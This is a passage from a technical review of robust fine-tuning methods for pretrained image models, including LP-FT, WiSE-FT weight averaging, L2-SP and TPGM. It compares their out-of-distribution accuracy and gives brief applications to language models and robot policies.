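LP-FT moved the features far less, as predicted. The other prediction, that the features of familiar images would move more than those of shifted ones, held in nine of ten comparisons (five datasets, two methods). But the difference on Living-17 is only about 11%, whereas in the linear network the features of inputs in untrained directions do not move at all. Photographs of brown bears and black bears have much in common, so training on one moves the features of the other. The measurements are good evidence that training the head first protects the features, but weaker evidence that uneven movement causes the errors.

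### Shortcuts that the head learns

*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) repeats the comparison on three of the same datasets. It also measures how similar each fine-tuned network's features are to the pretrained network's, on a scale where 1 means no change. For CIFAR-10, the accuracies below are averages over STL and CIFAR-10.1.

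| Fine-tuning data | Linear probing, OOD | Full fine-tuning, OOD | LP-FT, OOD | Similarity, full fine-tuning | Similarity, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet sketches | 80.1% | 45.2% | 79.9% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | 81.2% | 71.7% | 82.6% | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Trivedi and colleagues' results agree with those of Kumar and colleagues on DomainNet and Living-17, but not on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the same two CIFAR-10 tests, LP-FT was 4.8 points ahead of full fine-tuning for Kumar and colleagues, but 0.7 points behind for Trivedi and colleagues. Both groups used a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo v2 on ImageNet, so the difference probably comes from how they trained it. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 requires larger changes to the features than the other two tasks, which makes limiting those changes less useful.

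On DomainNet and Living-17, LP-FT barely changed the features. It needed very small learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, and frozen normalization layers to get acceptable results. Its OOD accuracy was close to that of linear probing, 0.2 points lower on DomainNet and 1.4 points higher on Living-17. Much of LP-FT's advantage over full fine-tuning on these datasets thus comes from staying near the solution that linear probing found.

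The first head therefore matters a lot, and it can have its own faults. Trivedi and colleagues point to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on simple cues, such as a texture or a background, even when a more complex feature is more reliable. If the head relies on such a cue, a second stage that makes only small changes will leave that reliance in place. The feature distortion theory doesn't cover this problem, which can occur even when the features are intact. Simplicity bias could also explain why effective robustness fades when only the head is trained, though Andreassen and colleagues did not test that.

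Trivedi and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing the linear probing stage, for example by perturbing the features during training or averaging several heads. They report that this improved OOD accuracy and other measures of reliability "to some extent". Without these changes, LP-FT had mixed results on those other measures. On CIFAR-10 images with synthetic corruptions such as noise, it scored 69.2%, compared with 74.3% for full fine-tuning.

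### The size of the head

The linear theory also leaves out the growth of the head's weights during linear probing in classification. The weights grow because a classifier trained with cross-entropy can keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger. Tomihari and Sato (2024) argue in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* that this growth itself protects the features.

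They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network's outputs as linear in small changes to its weights. The features φ(x) of an input then change by

η Σ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, V₀ is the head at the start of fine-tuning, and K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a step on training example xᵢ moves the features of x. The vector δᵢ is the difference between the correct answer for xᵢ (1 for the right class and 0 for the rest) and the model's predicted probabilities.

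Linear probing makes the predictions more accurate, which shrinks δᵢ and therefore the change in the features, in agreement with Kumar and colleagues. A larger head also reduces how far the features must move to produce a given change in the class scores. V₀ multiplies the error as it passes back to the features, then multiplies the change in the features as it passes forward to the scores. If the head is ten times larger, one step with the same errors moves the features ten times as far but changes the scores, through the features, a hundred times as much, so a given change in the scores requires only a tenth of the movement in the features.

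In experiments with a transformer on several language datasets, Tomihari and Sato found that the head grew much more in linear probing than in full fine-tuning, which is consistent with their analysis. A large head can make the model's predicted probabilities less reliable. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, corrects this without changing which class the model predicts.

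The analysis assumes that the weights move only a little, about as far as they would in one pass through the data, so it describes the beginning of fine-tuning better than the end.

### Prevention or delay?

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of what happens later in fine-tuning, using a task for which the pretrained features are good but incomplete. The correct output is the sum of m + 1 features, each of the form max(0, w·x). Pretraining has supplied m of them exactly, and fine-tuning has to find the last.

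One paper concludes that LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) "only delays feature distortion". In the correct solution, the head gives every feature a weight of 1. During linear probing one feature is missing, so the head compensates by giving the others too much weight. With one old feature, one new feature at right angles to it, and normally distributed inputs, the weight on the old feature is 1 + 1/π, or about 1.32. As fine-tuning learns the new feature, this weight has to fall back to 1. The old features change at the same time because LP-FT updates everything at a similar rate.

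In a simulation with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples, LP-FT did well for the first few passes and then got worse. By the end, it had distorted the known features about as much as full fine-tuning had. Linear probing kept them intact but could not learn the new feature.

Boursier and Flammarion analyze a remedy in which the head trains much faster than the backbone, so that it is always close to the best head for the current features. They prove that, in the limit of an infinitely faster head, the network learns the new feature and keeps the old ones. The number of examples this takes is proportional to the number of input dimensions and doesn't depend on how many features the network already has. Learning all the features from scratch would take about m times as many examples. The proof assumes that the features are at right angles and that the unused part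 of the network starts with very small weights. In practice, when Kumar and colleagues trained the head at ten times the backbone's learning rate on Living-17, they got 80.4% OOD accuracy, below the 82.6% they got with LP-FT.

This simulation tests the features, not OOD accuracy, because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. It is still relevant to LP-FT, because the features LP-FT loses could be the ones needed in a new domain. It also suggests that LP-FT should stop early, although Theorem 3.3 shows that early stopping does not fix full fine-tuning from a random head.

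LP-FT did preserve the features in a more practical setting, federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data and each then fine-tunes it for its own use. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) compared LP-FT with full fine-tuning on DomainNet and Digit5, a collection of digit datasets. Full fine-tuning changed the features severely, and global accuracy dropped significantly. LP-FT changed them less and kept global accuracy stable. It also did better when the two methods had the same loss on the organization's own data, so its advantage did not come from fitting those data less closely.

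### A benchmark with almost no gain

LP-FT raised average OOD accuracy by 9.6 points over full fine-tuning in Kumar and colleagues' ten tests. In Teterwak and colleagues' OpenCLIP comparison, it gained only 0.8 points over ERM, which is also full fine-tuning. None of these studies tested why the gains differ, so the explanations below are conjectures.

Part of the answer may be that the gain from training the head first varied a lot even in Kumar and colleagues' own results, where it was 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 but 25.2 on DomainNet. The later benchmark also includes DomainNet, but Kumar and colleagues trained on about 20,000 sketches from 40 classes, whereas DomainBed trains on several styles at once and on all 345 classes. More varied training data leave fewer feature directions untrained, so fine-tuning has less room to distort the features. The difference in training data can't be the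 full explanation, because ERM still ended up six points below the zero-shot model.

The starting features may also have been too poor for some of the tasks. Zero-shot accuracy on the camera-trap images of Terra Incognita was only 33.2%. If the features do not separate the animals well, linear probing finds a poor head, so the second stage starts with large errors and still changes the backbone a lot.

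The learning rate is another possible explanation. LP-FT worked for Trivedi and colleagues only with very small rates, and on ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried second-stage rates that were a tenth of those they tried for full fine-tuning. At a higher rate, or over a longer run, the second stage could undo the benefit of the first, as it did in Boursier and Flammarion's simulation.

Finally, some of the loss may come from the head. LP-FT replaces CLIP's zero-shot head with one trained on labeled images. If this lowers accuracy on new domains, protecting the backbone afterward won't recover it. Kumar and colleagues suggest starting from the zero-shot head instead.

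Running linear probing alone on the same backbone would help separate these possibilities. If its accuracy were also close to 66%, the problem would be in the features or the new head. If it were much higher, the second stage of LP-FT would be reducing accuracy, and the obvious changes to try would be a lower learning rate or fewer steps.

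## What does averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights achieve?

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP from its zero-shot head, whereas LP-FT gives it a new head before full fine-tuning. They then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, a method they call WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). CLIPood, the most accurate method in Teterwak and colleagues' comparison, also averages pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

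### From two sets of weights to one

Let θ₀ be all the weights of the zero-shot model, including the head made from caption embeddings, and let θ₁ be the same weights after ordinary fine-tuning. The final model has the weights

θ = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. A weight that was 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.60 afterward becomes 0.50 at a = 0.5. The result is a single network of the original size, so it costs no more to run than the fine-tuned model, and trying another value of a requires no new training.

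The effect is easiest to follow when fine-tuning changes only the head. Both models then compute the same features g(x), and

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − a)W₀ + aW₁] = (1 − a)g(x)ᵀW₀ + a g(x)ᵀW₁,

where W₀ is the zero-shot head and W₁ the trained one. Averaging the heads therefore gives exactly the average of the two models' class scores.

Suppose the zero-shot model gives two classes the scores (3.0, 1.0) and the fine-tuned model gives them (1.0, 1.6). The average at a = 0.5 is (2.0, 1.3), so the first class wins. This matches the zero-shot model's prediction because that model is more confident. Its scores differ by 2.0, while the fine-tuned model's differ by only 0.6. The second class would win only if a were above 0.77.

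Averaging the two models is useful if each is more confident on the images it handles better. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a model's two highest scores. The gap was larger for the fine-tuned linear head on ImageNet and for the zero-shot head under distribution shift.

### Results on shifted images

The main experiment used CLIP ViT-L/14 with images 336 pixels wide. The zero-shot figures below come from a new run, so they differ slightly from OpenAI's published figures.

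| Test set | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | WiSE-FT, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 under distribution shift. The averaged model beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on all six tests. It led the fine-tuned model by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 under shift, so higher ImageNet accuracy can't account for most of the improvement under shift. Moving the fine-tuned weights only slightly back toward the zero-shot model (a = 0.8) raised accuracy under shift to 73.3%, about the same as zero-shot, with 86.9% on ImageNet.

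Averaging also improved accuracy under shift when the encoder stayed frozen. Training only the head gave 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.6% under shift. Averaging the trained head with the original head lowered ImageNet accuracy to 83.7% but raised accuracy under shift to 75.9%. Both models had the same features, so this gain came from changing the head, not from undoing feature distortion.

Wortsman and colleagues then tested six other distribution shifts. They trained only the head for the two sets of video frames and updated all the weights for the other four. CIFAR-10.2 is another reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set. The iWildCam figures are macro F1 scores.

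| Shifted test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, a = 0.5 | Gain over fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| FMoW, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 3.5 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 23.2 |

The two largest gains, both on video sets, are the least impressive because the zero-shot model still beat the averaged model there, so WiSE-FT only recovered part of what fine-tuning had lost. The results on FMoW and iWildCam are more surprising, because averaging helped even though the zero-shot model was very poor on both. On iWildCam, the score on familiar cameras also rose, from 52.1 to 55.8, so part of the out-of-domain gain probably reflects a better classifier overall.

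The averaged model had higher in-distribution accuracy than the fine-tuned one on all seven datasets that Wortsman and colleagues used to compare them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.3%, which removes about half of the errors.

They also applied the method to BASIC, to ALIGN (another model pretrained on captioned images) and to a ViT-H pretrained on the labeled images of JFT. The JFT model has no text encoder, so they built its zero-shot head by manually matching 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT classes. Each cell below gives accuracy on ImageNet, then average accuracy over the five shifts.

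| Model | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | WiSE-FT, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3% / 58.1% | 81.3% / 53.8% | 81.7% / 63.0% |
| ALIGN | 76.4% / 74.6% | 88.2% / 75.0% | 86.3% / 78.4% |
| JFT ViT-H | 72.9% / 65.3% | 85.4% / 69.8% | 82.9% / 72.1% |
| BASIC-M | 81.4% / 74.5% | 86.2% / 73.2% | 85.6% / 77.3% |
| BASIC-L | 85.6% / 84.1% | 87.5% / 76.3% | 87.9% / 83.4% |

Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally gave higher accuracy under shift than fine-tuning alone in every case, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points for ALIGN and 2.5 points for the JFT model. BASIC-L, the strongest zero-shot model in the table, was slightly less accurate under shift after averaging than it was zero-shot.

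### Two learning rates that look alike

Wortsman and colleagues tested whether gentler fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 could avoid the trade-off and found that the right settings are hard to identify. After ten passes through ImageNet, learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

A user who has only in-distribution (ID) images can't tell which of these two models is better under distribution shift. With 5,000 validation images, a difference of 0.3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, and the model with the higher ID accuracy may still be less accurate under shift. Even a larger ID gain can come with a loss under shift. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced accuracy under shift by 8.

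Averaging made the learning rate matter much less. Even the model trained at 3 × 10⁻⁵ gave good results on both kinds of image once Wortsman and colleagues averaged it with the zero-shot model. Changing the learning rate, stopping early or penalizing distance from the starting weights never did better than choosing a good value of a.

The one alternative that kept up was another form of averaging. An exponential moving average updates a running average μ after each training step t:

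μₜ = βμₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ.

If the running average starts at the zero-shot weights, those weights still make up a share βᵀ of it after T steps, or about 37% with β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps. The procedure is then WiSE-FT applied to an average of the fine-tuned weights instead of the final fine-tuned weights.

### Why averaging weights usually fails

When fine-tuning changes the whole network, averaging the weights may no longer behave like averaging the outputs. For example, suppose a network with one feature weight b and a head v predicts vbx for an input x. The network predicts 2x both when v = 1 and b = 2 and when v = −1 and b = −2. Averaging these two sets of weights makes both v and b zero, so the averaged network predicts 0 for every input.

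A large network can compute the same thing with many different sets of weights, so two training runs from different random starts can be equally accurate even though their individual weights don't correspond. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two such networks gave a classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

A shared starting point makes this kind of mismatch less likely. Suppose fine-tuning moves the first network from v = 1 and b = 2 to v = 1.2 and b = 2.5, which changes its prediction from 2x to 3x. The averaged weights are 1.1 and 2.25, which give 2.475x, very close to the average prediction of 2.5x. More generally, Wortsman and colleagues prove that averaging weights is equivalent to averaging outputs if the outputs change linearly with the weights along the path from θ₀ to θ₁. Tomihari and Sato's analysis of LP-FT relied on the same linear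 approximation.

Researchers call two solutions linearly mode connected if error stays low along the straight line between their weights. Frankle and colleagues observed this for networks that share the first part of their training, and Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues observed it for two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained one. WiSE-FT instead averages a pretrained network with its own fine-tuned version, but the pattern looks similar. Accuracy along the path was always at least the correspondingly weighted average of the two endpoints' accuracies. Halfway along the path (a = 0.5), the large CLIP model reached 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% under shift, while the endpoints averaged 81.4% and 71.0%.

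Linear mode connectivity explains why the averaged network still works, but not why it is more accurate than both the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, or why this also holds for images unlike the fine-tuning data. Wortsman and colleagues leave open how error on familiar images relates to error on shifted images.

### Different mistakes

They suggest that the gain comes from the two models making different mistakes. They measured how often the models disagree when one of them is right, and compared this with two linear heads trained on separate halves of ImageNet. Although the zero-shot and fine-tuned models share a backbone, they disagreed in this way more often than the two heads did.

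An experiment with unrelated networks supports the explanation. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of an EfficientNet-B6 that shared no training with CLIP. Under shift, the combination scored 75.9%, compared with 73.4% for CLIP alone and 62.3% for the EfficientNet alone. On ImageNet, it scored 86.2%, slightly below the EfficientNet's 86.5%. The benefit therefore does not require a common starting point, but combining the models into a single network does. Otherwise, the user has to run both networks on every image.

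This account explains how averaging can keep the right answer when one model has it, but averaging can also produce the right answer when both models are wrong. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found that WiSE-FT correctly classified a substantial number of images that both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model had got wrong. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the number of these images exceeded the method's net gain in correct answers over the better of the two models. This is possible because averaging also loses some answers that one model had right.

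Their example is a brown dog standing on grass. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows stand on grass, and camels are brown. Both models use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses fur color.

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

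Both models respond to the dog's shape in the same way, but their errors favor different wrong classes, so the correct class scores highest after averaging. With only two classes, averaging outputs could not correct an example that both models get wrong, because both would predict the same wrong class.

Lin and colleagues call cues such as background and fur spurious features because their association with the label can change. In their theory, a model sums one vote from each feature it uses. Suppose there are three classes and a model uses two reliable features and three spurious ones, each of which has a 30% chance under shift of voting for each of the two wrong classes. Their formula gives 91.9% accuracy for one such model and 97.3% for a pair that share no features. (Counting the cases directly, with ties broken at random, gives 86.5% for the single model, which makes the pair's advantage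 larger.) The pair does better because more spurious features have to vote for the same wrong class to outvote the reliable ones.

Many domain generalization methods instead try to remove misleading cues. The averaged model keeps them, but has so many that no single one determines its answer.

Lin and colleagues tested the mechanism on handwritten digits accompanied by 32 colored patches, each of which predicted the digit in training but became unreliable at test time. At the mildest shift, two networks trained from different random starts scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. At the strongest shift the gain was smaller, from about 26% to 29.3%. Averaging helped little when there was only one colored cue, as expected from the theory, because both networks learned the same cue. These experiments averaged outputs, while WiSE-FT averages weights, so they support the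 idea about diverse cues more directly than they explain WiSE-FT. The evidence that the pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP models use different features is largely heat maps showing which parts of an image affected each prediction.

The theory also suggests why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs. In its simplified network, output averaging counts a feature that both models use twice as much as a feature that only one uses, and weight averaging counts it four times as much. The extra emphasis should help if the shared features are mostly reliable and hurt if they are mostly spurious.

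### When the fine-tuned model is too confident

Letting the more confident model decide is harmful if its confidence is unjustified. In the earlier example, suppose the fine-tuned model's scores were five times as large, (5.0, 8.0) instead of (1.0, 1.6). Its own prediction would be the same, but the average with (3.0, 1.0) would become (4.0, 4.5), and the second class would win.

Lin and colleagues found this problem in CLIP ViT-B/16. On ImageNet-A, the fully fine-tuned model was right 37% of the time but gave its chosen class an average probability above 70%. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the zero-shot model is more confident under shift. That measurement involved a trained linear head, and it compared the two models' scores with each other rather than with their accuracy.

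The proposed remedy, BANG, makes fine-tuning produce less extreme scores by using label smoothing and Mixup. Label smoothing might replace a target probability of 1 for the correct class with 0.8 and spread the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of images and labels. Averaging the resulting model with zero-shot CLIP raised accuracy under distribution shift from 63.0% to 64.9% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged (81.7% to 81.6%).

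Some of this could come from a better fine-tuned model, since the two techniques alone raised its accuracy under shift from 53.8% to 56.6%. To check, Lin and colleagues divided the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging. That nearly matched BANG, which is good evidence that the balance of confidence matters.

### Choosing a, and the model to average with

The best value of a depends on the images the model will be used on, and a user may have no labeled examples of those. Wortsman and colleagues recommend a = 0.5 by default. For their two main CLIP models, the best single value raised average accuracy by at most half a point over this default, though on ImageNet-A alone the difference reached 2.4 points. For other models, accuracy under shift peaked at different values of a, between 0.1 and 0.2 for BASIC-L and between 0.6 and 0.7 for the JFT model.

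ID accuracy can't be used to find the best value of a, but a cautious rule is to choose the smallest a that matches the fine-tuned model's ID accuracy. Applied to the published results for all six models, this rule selects values from 0.2 for BASIC-L to 0.9 for the JFT model. For every model, accuracy under shift is higher than after fine-tuning, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. These figures use ImageNet's test images to select a, so selecting it on a smaller validation set might give slightly worse results.

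The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. With one labeled image per class, the zero-shot model beat a trained linear head, and small values of a worked best. Larger values worked better as the number of images grew.

WiSE-FT's one firm requirement is that θ₀ must already be a classifier for the task. The ecologists' ImageNet network does not qualify because its new head starts with random weights, so there is no pretrained head to average with the fine-tuned one. CLIP qualifies for any classes that have names. The starting model doesn't have to be accurate, as iWildCam showed, but in Lin and colleagues' theory, combining a good model with one that has learned no reliable features is worse than using the good model alone.

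### Language models and robots

Weight averaging can be applied to any network, and researchers have used it to preserve several things besides accuracy on shifted images. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. This training can weaken other abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. In the paper's experiments with OpenLLaMA-3B, reading comprehension and translation from French got steadily worse as the reward rose, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

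One study averaged the weights of a model from just before RLHF, when it could already follow instructions, with its weights from just after. Early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights and several other remedies also preserved abilities the model had before RLHF, but they lowered its reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off between abilities and reward than nearly all of them. It also beat retraining on samples of the original pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when those samples were four times as large as the RLHF data.

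The effect of averaging varied by layer. Averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers improved both the reward and the other abilities, perhaps because all the tasks need similar basic features of words. Lin and colleagues therefore gave three blocks of layers different values of a, chosen to maximize reward for a fixed overall average. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32% and the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93. The gains are small, and some of the alignment tax remained. They also concern tasks other than the one being trained, unlike WiSE-FT's original results, which are for the same task on different images.

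Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied a different loss. Fine-tuning on worked solutions to math problems makes a model more likely to be right on one attempt, but its attempts also become more alike, so further attempts help less. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called Pass@k, is

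1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its average Pass@1 is 50% and its average Pass@4 is 94%. After more training, it solves the first problem every time and the second 20% of the time. Pass@1 rises to 60%, but Pass@4 falls to 80%.

Dang and colleagues averaged the final model with an early version of itself, saved after the first of ten passes through the fine-tuning data, rather than with the pretrained model. An equal average of the two had a higher Pass@1 than the final model and a higher Pass@k than the early one. On the benchmark MATH500, it did 5 to 7% better than the final model when a majority vote or a separate scoring model chose among many attempts. Reinforcement learning also reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model. Raising the randomness of the final model's attempts also made them more varied, but lowered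 Pass@1.

Most of these tests used new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and models with only 0.5 or 2 billion weights. In the one test that came closer to measuring OOD accuracy, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on general questions in math, science and coding, then tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Averaging the final weights with those from the third of five training passes again improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k, though a single year's competition has few problems.

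The work on robots is closer to the original use of weight averaging. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied generalist policies, which are networks that control a robot across a wide range of tasks. They fine-tuned a policy on a new task, then averaged its weights from before and after fine-tuning. In simulation and on real robots, the averaged policy outperformed both the pretrained and the fine-tuned one on variations of the new task that were not in the fine-tuning data. It also kept its ability to do other tasks, and repeating the procedure let a robot learn several skills one after another. The benefit grew with the amount of pretraining data, as one would expect if the pretrained policy supplies much of the robustness.

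## Which other fine-tuning choices preserve out-of-domain accuracy?

WiSE-FT corrects a model after fine-tuning, while other methods change the fine-tuning itself, usually by keeping part of the model or its training close to what it was in pretraining.

| Choice | What stays close to pretraining | Tests of OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP and learned distance limits | All the weights | DomainNet styles, ImageNet variants |
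| Low-rank and sparse updates | Most of the weights, exactly | DomainBed datasets |
| Finetune Like You Pretrain | The loss | iWildCam, FMoW, ImageNet variants |
| Masked images | Features of altered images | ImageNet variants only |
| AdamW, or a frozen first layer | The first layer | Living-17, Waterbirds, DomainNet, FMoW, Camelyon17 |

Gains found only on ImageNet variants are the easiest to get. Zero-shot CLIP already beats the fine-tuned model on most of these variants, so a method can do well just by changing the pretrained model very little. On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP performs poorly, so a method also has to learn the task.

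### Keeping the weights close

Fine-tuning often includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight toward zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed pulling the weights toward their pretrained values θ₀ instead. Their method, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), adds

(λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

to the loss. The new head has no pretrained values, so it keeps ordinary weight decay.

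The difference is largest where the fine-tuning data say little. Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature h in some direction, with its lowest point at w*. The penalty then moves the solution to

(h w* + λ w₀) / (h + λ).

If the pretrained weight w₀ is 1, w* is 3, h is 9 and λ is 1, L2-SP and weight decay give almost the same weight, 2.8 and 2.7. In a direction where the training images never vary, h is 0, so L2-SP leaves the weight at 1 while weight decay eventually shrinks it to 0. The pretrained weight in that direction may be useful in a new domain.

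When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-101 on small collections of scenes, dogs and objects, accuracy was 1.1 to 4.6 points higher with L2-SP than with weight decay. Fine-tuning on indoor scenes lowered accuracy on the pretraining task by 24.1 points with weight decay and 5.3 with L2-SP. These experiments measure ID accuracy and forgetting, not OOD accuracy. However, *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP did worse than weight decay on datasets unlike ImageNet.

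An alternative is a hard limit γ on how far each layer may move, as in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020). If a layer goes past its limit, the program pulls it back along a straight line:

θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖/γ).

If fine-tuning moves a layer a distance of 4 and the limit is 1, the layer keeps a quarter of its change. Choosing the limits is hard because there are so many possible combinations. *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (Tian, Dai and colleagues, 2023) counts 154 groups of weights in a ViT-B, so even two options per group would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations.

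TPGM learns the limits. It takes an ordinary training step, then holds the weights fixed and adjusts each γ to lower the loss on held-out ID images, then pulls the layers back within the new limits. The learned limits were tighter for layers near the input than for those near the output.

Tian and colleagues compared it with other methods on the same backbones. They fine-tuned on DomainNet's photographs and tested on four other styles, or fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Each cell gives ID accuracy, then average OOD accuracy.

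| Method | DomainNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | Same, 10% of the data | DomainNet, MoCo v3 ResNet-50 | ImageNet, CLIP ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 80.9% / 34.2% | 57.4% / 19.1% | 82.0% / 34.5% | 84.2% / 40.6% |
| Linear probing | 52.6% / 21.3% | 47.2% / 18.8% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 78.0% / 41.4% |
| Normalization layers only | 78.3% / 36.7% | 71.0% / 30.0% | 78.3% / 30.3% | – |
| Hand-set limit | 77.2% / 28.2% | 52.5% / 16.3% | 81.9% / 36.5% | – |
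| L2-SP | 82.1% / 38.3% | 61.4% / 23.0% | 81.5% / 36.2% | 84.1% / 40.4% |
| LP-FT | 80.8% / 36.8% | 64.1% / 23.6% | 82.9% / 36.8% | 83.5% / 40.2% |
| WiSE-FT | – | – | – | 82.1% / 50.7% |
| TPGM | 83.6% / 39.7% | 73.2% / 30.4% | 82.7% / 36.9% | 84.2% / 48.6% |

L2-SP improved accuracy under shift by about four points on DomainNet with CLIP and two with MoCo, but not at all on ImageNet. Tian and colleagues suspect that the penalty doesn't suit their training recipe for the transformer. TPGM had the highest OOD average in all three DomainNet comparisons, but it beat LP-FT by only 0.1 points with MoCo, and with a tenth of the data it barely beat training the normalization layers alone.

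On ImageNet, TPGM pulled the layers back toward the pretrained model only once, at the end of training. This makes it a version of WiSE-FT with a separate interpolation coefficient (α) for each layer. When the limits on how far layers could be from the pretrained model were tightened until in-distribution accuracy was about the same as WiSE-FT's, TPGM scored 51.4% under shift, 0.7 points more than WiSE-FT. Most of the benefit on ImageNet therefore comes from moving back toward the pretrained model, and only a little from treating layers differently.

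The theory behind TPGM is also less specific than the method. For a linear model that keeps a share s of its change, the expected error is at most

(1 − s)ετ + (ε + s‖θ − θ₀‖)τ⊥,

where ε is the distance from the pretrained weights to the ideal ones, and τ and τ⊥ are the average sizes of an input's parts inside and outside the directions covered by the training data. A good pretrained model has a small ε, which favors a small s. But the bound is a straight line in s, so it is always lowest at 0 or 1 and gives no reason to prefer anything in between.

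Later methods try to learn limits using fewer resources. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023) learns them without separate validation data, and *LARGO* (2025) combines them with low-rank fine-tuning.

### Updating only some of the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, it trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. The fine-tuned model can still end up far from the pretrained one, because those few weights can change a lot.

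In *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) update far fewer weights, at most a few thousand. They choose these from one linear layer in each transformer block. Before training, they compute the gradient of the loss separately for each source domain and keep the weights whose gradients are among the largest in every domain. They then drop weights whose gradients vary too much between domains, because changing a weight in a way that helps with photographs may hurt with sketches.

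The table gives average accuracy on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home with a CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | Backbone weights updated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters (small added layers) | 160,000 | 81.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86 million | 85.0% |
| LoRA | 150,000 to 300,000 | 87.4% |
| PEGO, a low-rank method for domain generalization | 290,000 to 580,000 | 87.9% |
| Joint parameter selection | 500 to 4,700 | 88.2% |

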